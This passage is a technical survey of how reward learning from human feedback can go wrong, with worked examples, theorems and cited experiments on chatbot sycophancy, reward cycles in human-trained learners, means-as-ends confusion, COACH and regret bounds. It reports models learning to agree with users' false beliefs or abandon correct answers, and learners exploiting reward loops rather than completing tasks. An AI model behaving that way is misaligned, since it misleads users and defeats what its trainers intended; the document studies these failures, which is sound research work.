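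The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the base policy almost always gives the same kind of reply. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident of the facts is largely protected. If the chatbot in the example had agreed 1% of the time before training, training at $\beta = 2$ would have raised that only to 2.7%. But stronger training removes this protection, and at $\beta = 20$ the same chatbot would agree more than 99% of the time.

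### Weak optimisation and the mean reward gap

To use the exact formula one needs the average of $e^{\beta \hat r}$ over each kind of reply. A simpler test works when $\beta$ is small, because $e^{\beta \hat r}$ is then close to $1 + \beta \hat r$. The change in agreement is approximately

$$\beta\, p\,(1-p)\,\big(\text{mean reward of agreeing replies} - \text{mean reward of correcting replies}\big).$$

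The difference in brackets is the mean reward gap. In the example it is 0.5, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the approximation gives a rise of 1.05 percentage points, and the exact rise is 1.06. At $\beta = 2$ the approximation gives 21 points, and the exact rise is 24.

By Theorem 2, if the covariance between a behaviour and the learned reward is positive on average over prompts, there is some $\beta_0$ such that training at any strength up to $\beta_0$ makes the behaviour more common. The theorem doesn't give a value for $\beta_0$, and at greater strengths the behaviour can become less common even though the average covariance is positive.

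For example, suppose agreeing replies earn a learned reward of 0 in 99% of cases and 5 in the other 1%, perhaps because those few are unusually charming. Corrections always earn 0.5. Agreeing replies average only 0.05, so the mean reward gap is −0.45 and the test predicts that agreement will fall. It does fall at first, from 30% to 29% at $\beta = 0.1$ and to 27% at $\beta = 0.5$. But at $\beta = 1$ each of the rare replies has a weight of $e^5 \approx 148$, and agreement rises to 39%. At $\beta = 2$ it reaches 97%. A developer who tried only the two weakest settings would see sycophancy fall and have no warning that it rises at stronger ones.

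Shapira and colleagues prove the opposite case, in which a few corrections earn very high rewards. Weak training then increases agreement, and strong training reduces it. Neither reversal can happen in the original two-reply example, where all agreeing replies have one reward and all corrections have another. The ratio $m_1/m_0$ there is $e^{0.5\beta}$, which exceeds 1 for every positive $\beta$.

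### From trainers' choices to the reward gap

The mean reward gap comes from the trainers' comparisons, and specifically from comparisons between an agreeing reply and a correcting one, which the paper calls mixed pairs. For each mixed pair, take the log-odds that trainers choose the agreeing reply. The average, with both replies drawn as the base policy would produce them, is the mixed-pair bias statistic:

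$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(\text{agreeing reply wins})}{P(\text{correcting reply wins})}\right].$$

Theorem 4 covers trainers whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some set of scores, which need not be the true rewards. In that case, $B$ is positive exactly when the mean reward gap is positive, and the proof shows that the two are equal. The loss used to fit the reward model is a constant plus the KL divergence between the trainers' choice probabilities and the model's. With unlimited data, the best fit matches every probability, so the divergence is zero. The difference in learned reward between any two replies then equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other, and averaging over mixed pairs gives $B$.

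For trainers who choose agreement 62% of the time, $B = \log(0.62/0.38) \approx 0.49$, the half-point gap used above. The Bradley–Terry model fits these trainers' choices perfectly. It fits wrong scores as well as right ones, so a good fit is no evidence that trainers are unbiased.

Agreement can win most comparisons even when the mean reward gap, $B$, favours correction. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are crude flattery and win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but $B$ is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09$. Shapira and colleagues prove that $B$ can favour correction even if agreement wins almost every time. In this example the reversal makes little practical difference. Agreement falls only when $\beta$ is below about 0.1, and at $\beta = 1$ it rises to 37%, because training has almost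 eliminated the crude replies and the remaining agreeing replies usually win.

Theorem 5 adds an error term for trainers whose choices don't fit any set of scores exactly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average difference, over mixed pairs, between the trainers' choice probabilities and those of the fitted model, and suppose that all of these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\text{mean reward gap} \;\ge\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta\,(1-\delta)}.$$

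The theorem divides by $\delta(1-\delta)$ because log-odds change quickly near 0 and 1, where a small error in a probability becomes a large error in reward. With $B = 0.49$ and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the theorem guarantees a gap in favour of agreement if the model's average error is below 4.4 percentage points. If probabilities can be as extreme as 1% and 99%, the limit drops to half a percentage point, which would be hard for a real reward model to meet.

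Without such a limit, the conclusion can fail. The paper constructs an example with two agreeing and two correcting replies in which $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted model's mean reward gap is −0.07. The trainers usually choose the first correction over one of the agreeing replies, that agreeing reply over the second correction, and the second correction over the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so the fitted model can only approximate the trainers' preferences.

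These results assume unlimited data, perfect optimisation and a reward function that can take any value for any reply. Limited data matters even in the small example, where with only 100 comparisons the share of choices for agreement would typically be about 5 points above or below 62%. The learned gap would then range from about 0.28 to 0.71, and agreement at $\beta = 2$ from 43% to 64%. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the limits of real reward models and training algorithms could also alter the effect.

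### Choosing the best of several replies

A developer can also use a reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-$N$ selection, the base policy writes $N$ replies to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest learned reward. Let $U(y)$ be the probability that a fresh reply from the base policy scores no higher than $y$. A particular draw wins if the other $N-1$ draws all score no higher, which has probability $U(y)^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ draws can be the winner. The same subtraction as before then gives Theorem 3:

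$$\text{change in } g = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big).$$

The proof assumes that no two draws tie. Draws do tie in the correct-or-agree example, but we can calculate its result directly. The system returns a correction only if all $N$ replies are corrections, so it agrees with probability $1 - 0.7^N$, which is 51% for two replies and 76% for four.

Best-of-$N$ selection depends only on how the replies rank, not on how far apart their rewards are. If trainers had preferred agreement 51% of the time, and the developer had enough data to detect that preference, the best of four replies would still agree 76% of the time. Training at $\beta = 4$ on the same choices would raise agreement only to 33%.

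### The smallest penalty that prevents a rise

A developer who can't remove the bias from the comparisons could subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the learned reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. This multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, so training now multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{-\beta\lambda}\, m_1/m_0$. Agreement stays at the base policy's level if this factor is 1, which requires

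$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}.$$

If $m_1$ is no larger than $m_0$, training doesn't raise agreement and no penalty is necessary. Theorem 6 proves that, among all policies that agree no more often than the base policy, the penalised one is closest in KL divergence to the policy that ordinary training would have produced. This is because a uniform penalty changes the balance between agreeing and correcting replies but not the relative probabilities within each group, and any other change would add to the divergence.

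In the correct-or-agree example, the penalty is 0.5 at every $\beta$. It brings agreement back to 30% but doesn't undo the harm of the bias. Matching the results of accurate trainers would take a penalty of 1.5, which equals the bonus that the biased trainers give to agreement.

The uniform penalty also doesn't change which agreeing replies training favors. In the example with a few charming replies, a penalty of 2.2 at $\beta = 2$ lowers agreement from 97% to 30%, but more than 99% of the agreeing replies are charming, compared with 1% before training. If charm makes a false belief more convincing, users may be worse off than before training, even though the chatbot agrees no more often.

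Shapira and colleagues leave testing their penalty in training to others. To apply it, a developer needs to know when a user's belief is false and needs a reliable way to detect agreement with that belief. They warn that the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for instance through selective framing that looks neutral.

Penalising one feature can also create problems elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. The strongest penalty cut the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments). Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at the base model's level. They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test replies can distinguish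 a successful correction from one that has moved the problem to another feature. They recommend checking replies from the newly trained policy and measuring several features at once.

### Experiments with public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often three public reward models favour agreement. The models had between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons. The tests used factual questions to which a user had added a mistake. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and wrongly suggests that it can. In others, the user challenges a correct answer by asking whether the chatbot is sure.

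For each prompt, they generated 64 replies with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then compared the average scores. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer and was similar for all three reward models. The correcting replies scored higher on most prompts, and the mean-gap test predicts that weak optimisation would reduce agreement on those prompts.

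They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-$N$ selection to replies from a different language model. As $N$ grew, agreement rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as predicted. This test is fairly easy to pass because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the replies, but it does show that a gap measured on one model's replies can carry over to another's. In a separate comparison, a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from, though one pair of models isn't enough to tell why.

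The instructions may have affected the scores by changing the style of the replies. A model told to support the user may write more warmly or assertively, and reward models may score such replies higher whether or not they agree with the user. The experiment did not control for length or sentiment. In addition, the theorems average over agreeing replies that the base policy would give without being told to agree, which may differ from those it gives when told to.

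*One Bias After Another* (2026) measures how often a reward model that scores the right answer higher switches to scoring a wrong answer higher once the user suggests it. Across four sets of questions, an older DeBERTa model switched 55–87% of the time, and the newer Skywork-Qwen-8B switched 20–37% of the time. Newer models are not uniformly better, since AllenAI-Llama-8B ranged from 27% to 76%. Removing an internal signal associated with agreement often lowered the switching rate, but it raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate on school mathematics problems from 76% to 89%.

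### Sycophancy in open training pipelines

The theorems explain how preference training can raise sycophancy from whatever level the base policy has, but not what determined that level. The base policy has usually been pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning). *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three language models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward.

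These results are consistent with Theorem 1, under which training can lower sycophancy as well as raise it. But they are evidence against the view that biased comparisons are the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. However, many of the fine-tuning examples were written by other language models that had been through preference training themselves. Bias from human trainers may have entered through those examples, and Yang and colleagues could not trace it.

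The answer also depends on which behaviour $g$ measures. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families and found that sycophancy covers two behaviours with different origins. Models fresh from pretraining already lean towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and a professor's suggestion moves them more than an unreliable stranger's. But if they have already given an answer, they mostly keep it when a user objects without giving a reason. The tendency to give way to such objections appears after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced this tendency in one family, Tülu 3, but in another, OLMo 2, the tendency increased at every stage.

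Yao and colleagues also found that counts of changed answers can mislead, because later training stages made models much more certain of their answers. The preferred answer's lead over the next-ranked answer grew by a factor of about two to twenty. A model can therefore change its answer less often than before even if the user's suggestion carries just as much weight.

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) present the evidence that is hardest to reconcile with the theory. They studied OLMo 3, which was trained with direct preference optimisation, a method that fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. They asked the model factual questions and had a user object after it answered correctly. Preference training raised the share of correct answers the model abandoned from 12% to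 32%.

When exactly one reply in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Treating this as a single choice probability gives a $B$ of about −2.1, so the theory predicts less agreement on those prompts. The signal for false agreement seems to have come instead from the models that wrote the replies. In the part of the data with the strongest effect, a large model wrote every preferred reply and a small one wrote every rejected reply, and the large model gave way to users 22.5 times as often. Training on this part alone produced a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when Blank and colleagues swapped the labels.

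The covariance formula still holds despite this result. Direct preference optimisation has an implicit reward, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$, for which the trained policy $\pi$ is the exact optimum, so this reward must have favoured giving way on the test questions. The step from comparisons to reward fails. Theorems 4 and 5 treat each prompt separately, as if the reward for a reply depended only on comparisons for that prompt, but a neural network generalises from one prompt to another, and only 4% of the OLMo 3 pairs involved conversations of more than one turn. Measuring $B$ on the training prompts therefore can't rule out a rise in sycophancy on other prompts. However, the OLMo 3 labels came from other models and a fixed rule, so the experiment tests how comparisons generalise, not whether human trainers are biased.

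## Counterexamples from trainers who reward each step

A trainer can praise every step in the right direction and scold every step in the wrong one, and a learner that maximises this feedback can still fail to learn the task. A single small environment is enough to prove this. The proof consists of describing the environment, finding the policy that earns the most feedback, and calculating how much true reward that policy collects. Such a counterexample shows that harm is possible, but how common it is depends on how people actually give rewards, which takes experiments to find out.

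### A cycle that pays better than the goal

Imagine a corridor of three squares. The learner starts on square A, next to it is square B, and after B comes the goal, which ends the run. Reaching the goal has a true reward of 1, and nothing else counts. The trainer gives +1 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away, and the discount factor is 0.9. Walking straight to the goal earns

$$1 + 0.9 = 1.9.$$

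Stepping to B, back to A, to B again and so on for ever earns

$$1 - 0.5\gamma + \gamma^2 - 0.5\gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{1 - 0.45}{1 - 0.81} \approx 2.9.$$

The learner has a choice only at B. Finishing from there gives a reward of 1. Going back gives a reward of $-0.5$ but lets the learner start the cycle again, for a total of $-0.5 + 0.9 \times 2.9 \approx 2.1$. The best policy under this feedback therefore never reaches the goal. Its true return is 0, compared with 0.9 for walking straight there.

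Cycling earns a higher return than finishing only if the punishment is mild and the discount factor $\gamma$ is high enough. If each step away is punished by $p$, the condition is $p < \gamma + \gamma^2 - 1$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the limit is 0.71. A punishment of exactly 0.71 would make the feedback a case of potential-based shaping, and both policies would earn 1.9. If the punishment stays at 0.5, cycling earns more only when $\gamma$ is above about 0.82.

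The trainer could also give a larger reward for the last step. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward above 2.1 would be enough, but at $\gamma = 0.99$ the reward would have to be about 25. Without discounting, the cycle's total reward grows without limit, so no reward for arriving can match it.

### How people use reward

Programmers had run into such cycles before, as with the bicycle that learned to ride in circles. Knox and Stone connected them to human trainers in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. In data from earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more reward than punishment, including some whose learners played Tetris very badly. If most feedback is positive, some loop of actions will probably earn a positive total. Knox and Stone called this the positive circuits problem.

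Knox and Stone tested the idea on a simulated car that has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They fitted a reward function to each of 19 trainers' feedback, then trained learners on these functions with various discount factors. Without discounting, all 19 functions led to the worst possible score, a failure to reach the top within 400 steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of them still led to that score. Knox and Stone watched five of the undiscounted learners, and each was moving in a loop. The learners also collected more predicted reward as they got worse at the task.

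These trainers had been teaching a learner that considered only the next reward, so they never had a chance to see a loop and stop rewarding it. Knox and Stone addressed this objection in a second experiment, in which 42 people taught a simulated robot to cross a grid while the robot used one of five discount factors during training. Success still fell as the discount factor rose. Some trainers tried to adapt, and one reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. Even so, 35 of the 42 reward functions contained a loop with a positive total, including half of those from trainers who punished more than they rewarded.

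A discount factor of 0 removes the problem because the learner looks only at the next reward. In the corridor, it takes the +1 at B and finishes. But the trainer then has to teach every step, and the learner can't discover a better route or find a way round a new obstacle. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports another remedy, letting the task continue after the goal. If reaching the goal put the corridor learner straight back on square A, finishing would earn +1 at every step, or 10 in total, while the cycle would still earn only 2.9. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the problem on simple tasks and sometimes removed it. The problem returned when the learner updated its estimates mostly for states near its current position, which a learner in a large environment might have to do.

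Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. People responded to each step on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). Of the 39, 36 gave a positive total to a loop that took a dog along the path and back through the garden to where it started, and the average total was 1.2. A belief that dogs ignore the future doesn't explain these rewards, because 92% said that a dog would accept two scoldings to get four praises.

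Ho and colleagues found two common strategies, each used by 17 people. One was to reward correct steps and punish incorrect ones. The other was to reward any step that stayed on the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could collect rewards by pacing up and down. Only one person gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises its total reward. Ho and colleagues conclude that most people use rewards to communicate, giving a treat to tell the dog that its last step was right and expecting the dog to understand it that way.

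*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, a longer paper by Ho, Cushman and colleagues, reanalysed the same 39 people's feedback. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a learner that maximised that feedback would have fallen into a cycle in 38 of the 39 cases. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 80 new people, half of whom used a scale of physical rewards and punishments and half a scale of praise and scolding. The wording made no detectable difference, and feedback from 71 of the 80 produced a cycle.

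People reduce their rewards as a learner improves. In another experiment from 2015, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. Their rewards for correct steps shrank, but on the last day 24 of them still gave the loop a positive total. The researchers had scripted the dog's moves and it walked the loop only once, so we can't tell whether people would keep rewarding a dog that did nothing else. The longer paper reports the same tendency to communicate when people trained programs that learned from their feedback. But because the researchers designed the path and garden so that cycles could occur, the rate of 36 in 39 applies to that task, not to trainers in general.

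### Treating means as ends

The corridor's trainer rewards progress on purpose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that a learner can get stuck in a similar way when people only make comparisons, because people often choose things for what they lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant that can't tell which is true might serve vegetables forever when it should have looked for a healthier ice cream.

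To make this precise, let $r(s)$ be the true reward of being in state $s$. Let $V^*(s)$ be the state's value, meaning how much more reward the best policy collects in the long run by starting there, relative to its average. A learned reward confuses the two if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it has the form

$$\hat r(s) = (1-\kappa)\,r(s) + \kappa\,V^*(s),$$

where $\kappa$ is above 0 and at most 1. The number $\kappa$ is the degree of confusion.

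Their example has three states, which we can call waiting, a chore and a prize. Waiting has a reward of 0, the chore −1 and the prize a large number $M$. At each step the learner can stay or try to move on. An attempt to leave the waiting state succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. From the chore, the learner can move directly to the prize, after which it returns to waiting, or it can stay at the chore indefinitely. The best policy always tries to move on, and it earns an average of $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$ per step. The worst policy stays at the chore and earns −1 per step.

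Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion can lead to this worst policy. For any fixed minimum degree of confusion, if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough, every policy that maximises the learned reward earns −1 per step.

Suppose $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The best policy then earns 0.97 per step. The chore's value is about 97 points higher than that of waiting, because the prize is only one step away. If $\kappa$ is 3%, and we count waiting as 0, the chore has a learned reward of $0.97 \times (-1) + 0.03 \times 97 \approx 1.9$. Moving on to the prize earns an average learned reward of about 1.0 per step, because the prize comes once every 102 steps. The learner therefore stays at the chore, and its true reward falls from 0.97 to −1 per step. With these numbers, any $\kappa$ above about 2% has this effect.

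Potential-based shaping can use state values without doing this damage, but here the learner collects a share of the chore's value at every step it stays.

Ordinary reward learning can produce this confusion. Suppose people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends, but the learning method assumes they only add up the rewards, including the last state's. This is the same kind of misspecification as in the example of the car speeding towards a wall. Marklund and colleagues consider comparisons between two single steps from the same state. The starting state's reward cancels out, so the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in value between the two end states. The method treats this as a difference in reward. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so $\kappa = 1$. In the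 three-state example with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the learner ends up with the worst policy whenever $M$ is above about 1.01. For longer clips, Marklund and colleagues expect a mixture of reward and value.

The error does so much harm in this environment because the learner can't visit the prize often but can stay indefinitely in a state with a high value and a poor reward. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in other environments with these properties, but they leave a general theorem to future work.

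For evidence from larger environments, Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, who trained learners to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key and complete the level. The learner climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level ends the game, so the learner can't repeat that success, but it can stay on the rung indefinitely. In *Private Eye*, the learner moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a different fault in the learned reward. Both games fit the pattern, but Marklund and colleagues don't measure how closely the learned rewards match their formula, and they acknowledge that their definition is probably too strict for real cases.

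The correct-or-agree chatbot can't get stuck like this, but one that learns over many conversations could. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer. If the learned reward counts each short success as good in itself, and cured patients stop coming, the AI may get the most reward by never asking patients to resist for more than a minute.

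### Feedback as a comment on the current policy

The corridor learner fails because it adds up the trainer's feedback. A learner that treats each piece of feedback as a comment on the last step can learn the right policy from the same feedback. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduces one such method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans).

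An initial experiment tested what people's feedback depends on. Participants trained a virtual dog that had so far taken a bad route through forbidden squares, an acceptable detour or the best route. In the final round, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave its first step an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously taken the bad route, −18.3 if it had always taken the detour and −10.8 if it had taken the best route. A fixed reward for each state and action can't describe this feedback, because participants praised or criticized the same step depending on how the dog had behaved before.

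MacGlashan and colleagues model such feedback with the advantage function,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the current policy $\pi$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following $\pi$ from $s$ onward. The advantage is positive if the action is better than what the learner usually does. In the corridor, a learner that finishes from B half the time would get +0.16 for finishing and −0.16 for going back. As the learner comes to finish every time, the praise shrinks to zero and the criticism grows to −0.19.

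After each step, COACH changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)},$$

where $f$ is the feedback and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. Dividing by $\pi(s,a)$ compensates for the fact that common actions get feedback more often.

We can now give COACH the original +1 and −0.5. Suppose that it finishes from B with probability $q$, and that $\theta$ is the log-odds of finishing. The average change at B is then proportional to

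$$q(1-q) \times 1 + (1-q)(-q) \times (-0.5) = 1.5\,q\,(1-q).$$

This is positive for every $q$ between 0 and 1. Praise for finishing and criticism for going back both push the policy towards finishing, so this learner reaches the goal with the same feedback that trapped the other one.

In general, COACH reaches a local optimum if the average feedback equals $Q^\pi(s,a)$ minus an amount that doesn't depend on the action. Advantage feedback meets this condition, but to give it exactly, a trainer would have to know the learner's policy, which in practice they can only estimate by watching. People's feedback also doesn't match the advantage function closely. A dog that took its usual detour should have received about zero, not −18.3. In the eight-day experiment, people still rewarded a dog that already made no mistakes, although the advantage of its correct steps would have been zero.

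MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a wheeled robot, which learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. An earlier method, TAMER, learned three of them. TAMER predicts the trainer's feedback for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. Even praise can therefore be counterproductive. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying near a ball. A single, weaker reward for staying then lowered TAMER's prediction for that action, and the robot drove off. The comparison is informal because one of the researchers was the trainer, but it shows how much the effect of a reward depends on the learner.

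COACH's protection against cycles is limited. People react late and sometimes want to reward a whole sequence of actions, so the version on the robot keeps a trace of earlier decisions and applies each new piece of feedback to them too. The trace fades by a factor $\lambda$ at every step, so earlier decisions get credit for later feedback just as they would with a discount factor. In the corridor, a trace with $\lambda$ above about 0.82 would bring the cycle back.

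### COACH with three kinds of feedback

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) examined what COACH learns from different kinds of feedback. A trainer might report the true reward of each step (reward feedback), mark an action 1 if it matches the policy they have in mind and 0 otherwise (policy feedback), or report the advantage (advantage feedback).

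They argue that the original COACH can fail with reward feedback because it ignores the task's discount factor. In their example, going left earns 4 points and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately and nothing after. At $\gamma = 0.5$, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10. Without discounting, COACH values left at 14 and wrongly chooses it. A fading trace can partly imitate discounting, but the theory behind these methods also requires giving less weight to decisions made late in a run, which the trace doesn't do.

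Shah and colleagues say that policy feedback leads the original COACH to a poor policy for the same reason, but give no example. This seems doubtful if the feedback never stops, because the trainer's target policy earns the maximum mark at every step, whatever the discount factor. They accept the original argument that COACH converges with advantage feedback.

Shah and colleagues' own variant, episodic COACH or E-COACH, multiplies each update by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the run began, and its trace doesn't fade. Its average update therefore equals that of REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that adjusts a policy to raise its expected return, so E-COACH maximises the discounted total of the feedback. This is the right aim if the feedback is the true reward, and they show that E-COACH then converges to a local optimum or a saddle point (a place where the updates average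 zero although better policies are nearby). E-COACH also works with exact advantage feedback, because the advantages of later actions average zero under the current policy, so only the mark for the current action affects the average update.

The proof for policy feedback needs stronger assumptions, including that every policy that is best under the feedback is also best for the true task. If the learned policy differs from such a policy by at most $\delta$, its regret is at most $W\delta$, where $W$ bounds the size of the true values. The paper defines $W$ at the starting state, but it must cover every state for the proof to hold. The proof also assumes that E-COACH comes within $\delta$ of a best policy, although the convergence result guarantees only a local optimum or a saddle point.

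The proof also adds up the feedback for ever. If every action matches the target policy, the total is $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$, and no other policy can earn more. But if the run ends at the goal, so does the feedback. For the corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are:

| Feedback | Step towards the goal | Step back | Total for going to the goal | Total for cycling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
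| Original trainer | 1 | −0.5 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| True reward | 0, then 1 on arrival | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Policy feedback | 1 | 0 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Advantage, once the learner always goes to the goal | 0 | −0.19 | 0 | −0.9 |

With policy feedback, the learner earns more by cycling than by finishing, even though the trainer has marked every action correctly. E-COACH would learn to cycle here. It would also learn to cycle from the original trainer's +1 and −0.5, whereas COACH without a trace learns to finish from the same feedback. Shah and colleagues found that E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, but the corridor shows that their theorem doesn't extend to every task that ends at a goal. To meet the theorem's assumptions, the learner would have to stay at the goal while the trainer kept marking each step as correct. Going to the goal would then earn 10,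 compared with 5.3 for cycling.

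## Bounding the harm from above

In the example of the chore and the prize, confusion of only 3% did enormous harm, but it made the chore's reward 2.9 points too high, which isn't a tiny error. If the learned reward is close to the true reward in every situation, we can prove a limit on the harm with a few lines of algebra. It is harder to prove that slightly biased trainers produce a learned reward close to the true one, and the two main analyses of that question differ sharply in tone.

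### Small errors in the reward

Suppose the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most $d$ at every step. Over a whole run the discounted errors add up to at most $d + \gamma d + \gamma^2 d + \dots = d/(1-\gamma)$. The expected return of any policy under the learned reward, $\hat J(\pi)$, is therefore within $d/(1-\gamma)$ of its true expected return $J(\pi)$. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest learned return. Its regret splits into three parts:

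$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The first and last brackets are at most $d/(1-\gamma)$ each. The middle one is never positive, because no policy has a higher learned return than $\hat\pi$. So

$$\text{Regret}(\hat\pi) \le \frac{2d}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor of 2 is needed, and can't be made smaller, because the learned reward can undervalue the best policy and overvalue another one at the same time. For example, a learner might choose at every step, forever, between an action worth just under $2d$ and an action worth nothing. If the learned reward is $d$ too low for the first and $d$ too high for the second, the learner picks the worthless action every time. With $d = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, it loses nearly 4 in total discounted reward.

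The bound also holds when the learner controls how long a run lasts, a case where the argument about adding a constant fails. The robot that wandered instead of finishing its task was marked 0.2 too high for wandering and 0.1 too low for finishing. With $d = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 4, and the robot lost 1. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives a bound for trainers who are wrong about what the learner can do, also with $1-\gamma$ in the denominator.

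In the correct-or-agree example, the biased trainers teach a reward half a point higher for agreement. Comparisons determine rewards only up to an added constant, so we can score correction 0.25 and agreement 0.75. Each score is then wrong by 0.75, so $d = 0.75$. A single reply involves no discounting, so the bound is $2d = 1.5$, which is useless here because the learner can't lose more than 1 point. If $d$ were below 0.5, the errors would be too small to cancel the one-point advantage of correction, and a learner that maximised the learned reward would have no regret.

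The same reasoning applies to best-of-$N$ selection, where the chosen reply has a true reward within $2d$ of the best of the $N$ draws. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) proves a regret bound for it that grows with the reward model's largest error. The paper also reports that a softer version of the selection rule reduced the damage from optimising too hard in an experiment with a weak reward model.

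### Training with a penalty for change

Most chatbots train with a KL penalty, so the useful comparison is between the policy trained on the learned reward, $\pi_{\hat r}$, and the policy that the true reward would have produced, $\pi_r$, from the same base policy at the same $\beta$. Dividing one exact solution by the other gives

$$\frac{\pi_{\hat r}(y)}{\pi_r(y)} = e^{\beta(\hat r(y) - r(y))} \cdot \frac{Z_r}{Z_{\hat r}}.$$

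The first factor lies between $e^{-\beta d}$ and $e^{\beta d}$. Each $Z$ is an average of $e^{\beta \times \text{reward}}$ over the base policy's replies, so changing every reward by at most $d$ multiplies $Z$ by a factor in the same range. Training on the learned reward therefore multiplies or divides the probability of any reply by at most $e^{2\beta d}$.

With $d = 0.75$ and $\beta = 2$, the limit is $e^3$, or about 20. Agreement rises about tenfold, from 5.5% under accurate trainers to 54% under biased ones. The odds of agreeing rise by a factor of 20, but the probability can't, because 20 times 5.5% is more than 100%. The bound is almost exact for rare replies. If the base policy had agreed only 1% of the time, agreement would have been 0.14% under accurate trainers and 2.7% under biased ones, which is 19.6 times as much.

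If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, the limit on probabilities also keeps the loss of true reward to at most $(e^{2\beta d}-1)/(e^{2\beta d}+1)$. At $\beta = 2$, errors of 0.05 can lower true reward by at most 0.10. In the correct-or-agree example, they raise agreement from 5.5% to 6.6%, which lowers true reward by 0.011.

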